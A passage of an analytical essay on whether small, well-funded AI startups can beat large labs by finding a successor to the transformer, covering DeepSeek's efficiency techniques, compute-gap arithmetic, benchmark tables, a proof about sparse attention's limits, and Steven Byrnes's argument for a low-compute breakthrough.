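Secrecy can also drive researchers away. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the startup Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to people who wanted to publish. The staff Nolan interviewed also gave other reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay and low morale, so the rules are at most part of the explanation.

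Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the transformer already has a successor, because outsiders can't easily tell a lab that switched to a hybrid from one that tried a hybrid and gave up. European regulators are better placed to find out, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of weights and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act does not require them to publish it.

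## Core Automation, DeepSeek and the chances of a smaller team

Several new companies are betting that no large lab has secretly found a successor to the transformer, and that a team with far fewer chips can find one first. Their best precedent is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that has kept its models within months of the leading ones on a much smaller budget, mostly by redesigning parts of the transformer.

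### Core Automation and the other new labs

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, they want to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting by automating their own research. Small teams would direct AI agents to do work that used to take a whole organization. Besides a new architecture, the founders want learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning.

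Core Automation raised $100 million in its first round from investors including Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026), a market-research profile. In May 2026 the company had no product, price list or publicly available model. In August it was seeking up to $500 million more, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing reported by Axios.

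Tworek wants models that need 100 times less training data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Flapping Airplanes, the other startup in the article, has a similar aim and raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. It estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. A rough count supports the lower part of that range. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words by the age of 20, or around 190 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion tokens, about 240,000 times as many. The count leaves out what a person sees and touches, so it probably overstates the difference.

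A small lab would benefit greatly from a model that needs less data, because the computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens. A model of the same size that needed 100 times less data would therefore have a compute multiplier of about 100, unless it needed more computation per token.

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy and raised $50 million. She told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that most labs won't quadruple the size of their models every year, because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Adaption Labs changes a model's behavior while it answers, without changing its main weights. One method picks small add-on modules to suit the question. Another, dynamic decoding, changes the probabilities of the next token. If a model gives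 "color" a 50% probability and "colour" 40%, doubling the weight of British spellings and rescaling would give 36% and 57%. These methods can run on top of a transformer, so large labs could add them to their own models fairly easily.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The newest of the group is Noeri, which the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

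| Company | Money raised | Main idea | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Automation | $100 million by May 2026 | Models that learn after release; agents that run the research | No product by May 2026; helped run a programming contest |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learning from far less data | Still doing research when it announced its funding |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Adapting a model without changing its weights | Described its methods in February 2026, without test scores |
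| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by late 2025 | Secret | No released model by the end of 2025 |
| Noeri | $110 million | AI that improves itself | Launched in November 2026 |

### The case for a small team

Large labs have good reasons to avoid unusual designs. In a January 2026 interview, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), Tworek compared the labs to makers of commercial airplanes, whose products look alike because economics pushes them toward the same design. Customers can switch to a rival's model at any time, so a lab that spends a year exploring risks losing them. He added that with 100 researchers who all think the same, "you essentially have one researcher."

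Copying the large labs would be worse for a newcomer. According to 许, Tworek told MTS that hiring some researchers to train transformers the way OpenAI and Anthropic do is a losing game. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, where loss falls as C^(−0.05), a lab with one thirtieth of the compute and the same methods ends up with a loss 19% higher. That is a very large gap, because doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3%.

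Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest computer. The researchers who built the transformer used no more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. He also said that a large lab's research budget is smaller than it looks, because much of its compute goes to serving customers. This is true, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, excluding the cost of serving customers. That is more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

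Tworek also argues that coding agents have made experiments quicker to run. He hopes to cut an experiment from a month to a day, but that thirtyfold speedup would require agents to shorten the training as well as the programming. If a month-long experiment consists of 20 days of programming and 10 days of training, and agents speed up only the programming, by a factor of 30, the experiment still takes almost 11 days, a speedup of a little under three times.

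He also somewhat overstates how timid large labs are. According to The Decoder, he complains that they all optimize the same transformer, but Google has published Titans and Hope, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to explore new architectures. The economic pressure he describes probably makes large labs slow to commit to a new design, but discourages them much less from looking for one.

### What AI agents add to the search

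ASI-Arch, a system that Chinese researchers described in 2025, gives a rough idea of what automated architecture search can do. Its agents proposed new linear-attention layers, wrote the code, trained small models and analyzed the results. They ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers reported that 106 of the designs beat earlier linear attention. A university could afford such a search, which would cost about $60,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, or under $600 per successful design.

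The 106 successes probably include some flukes. If all 1,773 ideas had been useless, testing each one once at the usual 5% threshold would still have produced about 89 apparent improvements. The agents retested promising designs in larger models, which removes some flukes, but even those models were small. Small tests are also a poor guide to linear attention, because both MiniMax's version and the Performer compared worse with ordinary attention as models grew.

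Retesting all 106 designs at $100,000 each, the cost of Allen-Zhu's largest architecture experiments, would come to $10.6 million. Core Automation could pay that from its first funding round. A small lab with venture funding can therefore afford both the search and a decent second test, and would run short of money only when a design needs a full-scale run.

The researchers also found that the number of good designs grew in proportion to the compute they used. If that holds up, a lab with 30 times as many chips would find 30 times as many good designs, so automated search doesn't inherently favor small teams.

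Writing chip code used to be a serious obstacle for unusual designs, but agents have since become good at it. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, won a GPU programming contest at the MLSys conference with code written entirely by Claude and GPT models. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp describes entering the contest that Core Automation ran with the GPU Mode community. The task was to speed up QR decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. Using OpenAI's Codex, sankalp produced a program 232 times faster than the starting version and finished 12th.

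These results weaken part of Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery, since a team can now get expert-level code cheaply for a design that suits the chips badly. They are less relevant to finding the design, because a chip program is either correct or not and can be timed in seconds, while nobody knows the value of an architecture until a large model has finished training. Tworek told MTS that agents follow precise instructions well but have mostly poor ideas, and he expects human researchers to matter for at least two more years.

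Large labs have the same agents and more of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Sacra points out that Google has already used AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, to improve its infrastructure. Small labs also have to rent many of their agents from the companies they hope to beat, and Anthropic restricts the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing rival language models.

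### Thirty times less compute

A lab's effective compute is the amount it has multiplied by the compute multiplier of its design. Suppose a small team has 1 unit, its rival has 30, and the team finds a design with a multiplier of 10:

| Situation | Small team | Rival | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same design | 1 | 30 | 30 times |
| The small team alone has the new design | 10 | 30 | 3 times |
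| The rival copies it | 10 | 300 | 30 times |
| The rival copies it and triples its compute | 10 | 900 | 90 times |

So a tenfold gain isn't enough to overtake this rival even before it copies the design. A gain that large would also be hard to achieve. Most of the transformer upgrades that Gundlach and colleagues measured had a multiplier below 2, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers had one of about 8 to 29 at the sizes they trained. A small team with a constant gain would need a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer just to get close. If the new design had a steeper scaling curve instead, copying would hurt the team even more, because the rival could use the design with more compute.

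Thirtyfold is a low estimate of the gap for small labs. Even if Core Automation raised the full $500 million and spent it all on compute in one year, OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 would be 100 times as much.

The small team can narrow the gap by putting a larger share of its compute into a single run. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went into the final training runs of released models. If the rival uses 3 of its 30 units this way and the small team uses half of its 1 unit, the rival has 6 times as much compute in final runs, instead of 30 times. A tenfold multiplier would then put the small team ahead, by 5 effective units to 3. The small team could have the better model for a while, but the rival could respond by shifting compute from experiments to training, and it would have learned more from those experiments in the meantime.

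The small team could use the time before rivals copy its design to win customers, raise money and buy more chips. Tworek thinks such leads can compound, as OpenAI's did after it scaled up Google's transformer. But Google took years to respond at full scale, and no large lab is likely to wait that long again.

### How DeepSeek reduced the cost of a transformer

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund. His team kept the transformer but changed its key-value cache, feed-forward layers and attention to use much less memory or computation.

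DeepSeek-V2 introduced the compressed cache, called multi-head latent attention, in May 2024. In an ordinary attention layer with 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, every token adds 32,768 numbers to the cache. DeepSeek-V3, which has layers of that shape, stores only 576 per token, making the cache 57 times smaller. Each layer multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix that shortens it to 512 numbers, and stores another 64 that encode position. To process later tokens, the layer reconstructs the keys and values from the short vector with other learned matrices. The compression loses some information, but training determines what the short vector keeps.

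DeepSeek's mixture of experts uses many small experts instead of a few large ones. In most layers of V3, each token uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256. If the model instead had 32 experts, each eight times as large, and used one per token, it would do the same amount of arithmetic but have only 32 options.

Without correction, a few experts would get most of the tokens and the rest would learn little. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but the penalty can interfere with learning. DeepSeek's training program instead keeps a small adjustment for each expert, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is idle.

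DeepSeek added sparse attention in September 2025, with an experimental version of V3.2. Before the main attention step, a small indexer compares a short query for the new token with a short key for every earlier token. It picks the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores, and the full attention heads process only those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the tokens. The indexer still examines every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but each comparison takes much less compute.

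Sparse attention also makes it easier to move the cache out of expensive memory. *LeanSparse* (2026) describes a system that keeps the indexer's short keys on the graphics processor and the rest of the selected layers' cache in the server's ordinary memory. For each new token, the graphics processor needs only the entries that the indexer picks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (April 2026) combines these ideas. Some layers merge the stored entries of neighboring tokens before the indexer chooses among them. Others merge many more tokens and then attend to all the merged entries. A sliding window gives the model exact access to the most recent tokens. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the operations per new token that V3.2 would need, although it uses more weights per token.

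V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, shrinks the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first large model. At a million tokens, the old design needs about 389 GB and the new one 0.89 GB. (Raschka's gallery lists about 3 GB for the new model, perhaps because it counts more bits per number.) Most of the new savings come from storing each number in 4 bits and from letting several layers share one set of stored entries and, in some cases, one list of selected tokens.

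V4.1-Flash also uses less computation to read a token than to write one. Its 40 layers are split into two halves, and the long-range keys and values for the upper half come directly from the output of layer 20. Most tokens in a prompt can therefore skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes. An agent that reads 100,000 new tokens of code and writes 2,000 needs about half as much computation as it would if every token went through all 40 layers.

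All of this is absorption. DeepSeek itself describes V4.1-Flash as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

### What DeepSeek's models cost and how they scored

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for about two months. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many. V3 still scored higher than Llama on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 75.9 to 73.3, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.0.

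The $5.576 million excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the chips, which probably cost more than $50 million. Many headlines in January 2025 compared the cost of one run with the total spending of American labs, which made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was. The comparison with Llama is fairer because it compares single runs, and it suggests a multiplier of about ten. Architecture accounts for only part of that, since DeepSeek also had different data and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

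DeepSeek's training compute grew slowly in its later runs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. By that rule, V4.1-Flash took only about 1.3 times as much compute as V3, and V4-Pro about 2.9 times as much, before any reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with leading models from other companies, all at their highest effort settings:

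| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (expert scientific tasks) | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
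| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |

V4.1-Flash matches the American models on everyday software work but is well behind on tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek attributes that gap to the size of its rivals' models. The narrow wins don't mean much, because the score depends on the agent program that runs the model. On DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash scored from 65.5 to 74.2 with different agent programs, and the table shows the best result. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5, which was already available, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same month.

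DeepSeek's newest language model is V4.1-Flash-1017, from October 17, 2026, according to the release list the company keeps updating (DeepSeek, 2025). Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's claim of "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs".

### How quickly rivals followed

DeepSeek published its designs and weights, so rivals could start copying immediately. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, lists the Chinese labs that adopted sparse attention after September 2025. With MiniMax's release date added, the delays were:

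| Lab | First model with sparse attention | Months after DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (February 2026) | 5 |
| MiniMax | M3 (June 2026) | 9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | 11 |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview (August 2026) | 11 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 13 |

A small lab might therefore have most of a year before several rivals caught up. The delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unknown.

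DeepSeek's lead in efficiency did not make its models the most capable. In its report on V4, DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best closed models. This fits the table of effective compute, where a tenfold efficiency gain reduces a thirtyfold gap to threefold. DeepSeek is therefore a good precedent for catching up with less compute, but Core Automation is aiming for more than that.

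DeepSeek is no longer short of money either. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan in total (roughly $15 billion), led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That is about 30 times what Core Automation was seeking in August.

### Whether sparse attention holds DeepSeek back

Ding, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suspects that sparse attention is part of the reason open models trail closed ones. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that the gap was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and he puts the lag for open models with sparse attention at about six months by late 2026. The gap widened as the open labs adopted sparse attention.

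He also proved that sparse attention has a limit, using a puzzle called Andreev's function. The input is a table of bits followed by several blocks of bits. Each block gives one binary digit of an address, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The answer is the table entry at that address. Suppose the table is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, counting positions from 0, and the blocks are 10, 11 and 01. The digits are 1, 0 and 1, so the address is 101, which is binary for 5, and the answer is 0.

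A transformer with ordinary attention needs two layers for this, one to count the 1s and one to look up the entry. Ding showed that a sparse model with a fixed number of layers and a small state per token does little better than guessing on random inputs if each token can read too few others, even when information from every token could in principle reach the output. He compares the puzzle to debugging a large program, where a model has to combine clues from many files before it knows which function to read.

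The proof doesn't explain the lag, though. Ding also shows that a sparse model with L layers can solve the puzzle whenever k^(L−1) is at least the size of the table, where k is the number of tokens each token can read. With DeepSeek's original setting of k = 2,048, three layers can handle a table of 4 million entries, and V4.1-Flash has 38 sparse layers. A task that needed many such lookups in a row might still run out of layers sooner than it would with ordinary attention. Ding describes his result as "conceptual rather than quantitative" and accepts that differences in compute and training data contribute to the lag. Given how much more the American labs spend, those differences seem more likely to explain it.

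### Byrnes's argument for a breakthrough with little compute

All of these calculations assume that the largest training runs produce the best model. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, rejects that assumption in "Foom & Doom" (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden jump in AI's abilities.) He expects language models to stall before they reach human-level general intelligence, and a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain to take their place.

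Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The same learning machinery lets people pick up languages, invent physics and run companies, though evolution prepared them for none of the modern versions of these tasks. He concludes that a fairly simple core algorithm for intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet. The size of the genome gives this some support, since it holds about 750 MB of information for the whole body, less than the 1 GB needed to store a language model with a billion one-byte weights.

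He guesses that once the new kind of AI starts to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with forecasts that assume millions. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card could run a system as capable as a person. Language models would already do everything an early version could do, so it would attract little attention, and a small group could go from an obscure result to a decisive lead before anyone else reacted.

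The compute part of the argument is plausible. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. One Nvidia H100 can do about that many. Twenty years of learning at that rate would take 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 175,000 chip-hours, and cost about $530,000 at $3 an hour. With 1,000 chips it would take a week, if the learning could run in parallel. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times as many as this run would need, so a regulator who watched only for large training runs could miss it.

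However, the argument depends mostly on Carlsmith's condition about having the right software. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that a few people can find it. Small groups have announced brain-inspired designs before, and in one of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the brain-like part contributed almost nothing.

The transformer's history partly supports each side. Its advantage showed up on a machine with eight chips, as Byrnes would expect, but turning it into GPT-3 took three more years and a training run that cost millions of dollars. Byrnes can reply that a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need as much training text, and nobody can rule this out before someone builds one.

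Byrnes's premise about language models looks weaker than it did in 2025. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, language models may help to find whatever replaces them, and the labs with the most agents would have the best chance of finding it first. By his own estimate of 30 person-years of work, a small team could also lose its lead quickly. Ten people would need three years, while a lab with 500 researchers could in theory finish in about three weeks. Research doesn't divide that neatly, but a small group following his approach would still have to stay unnoticed until it had nearly finished.
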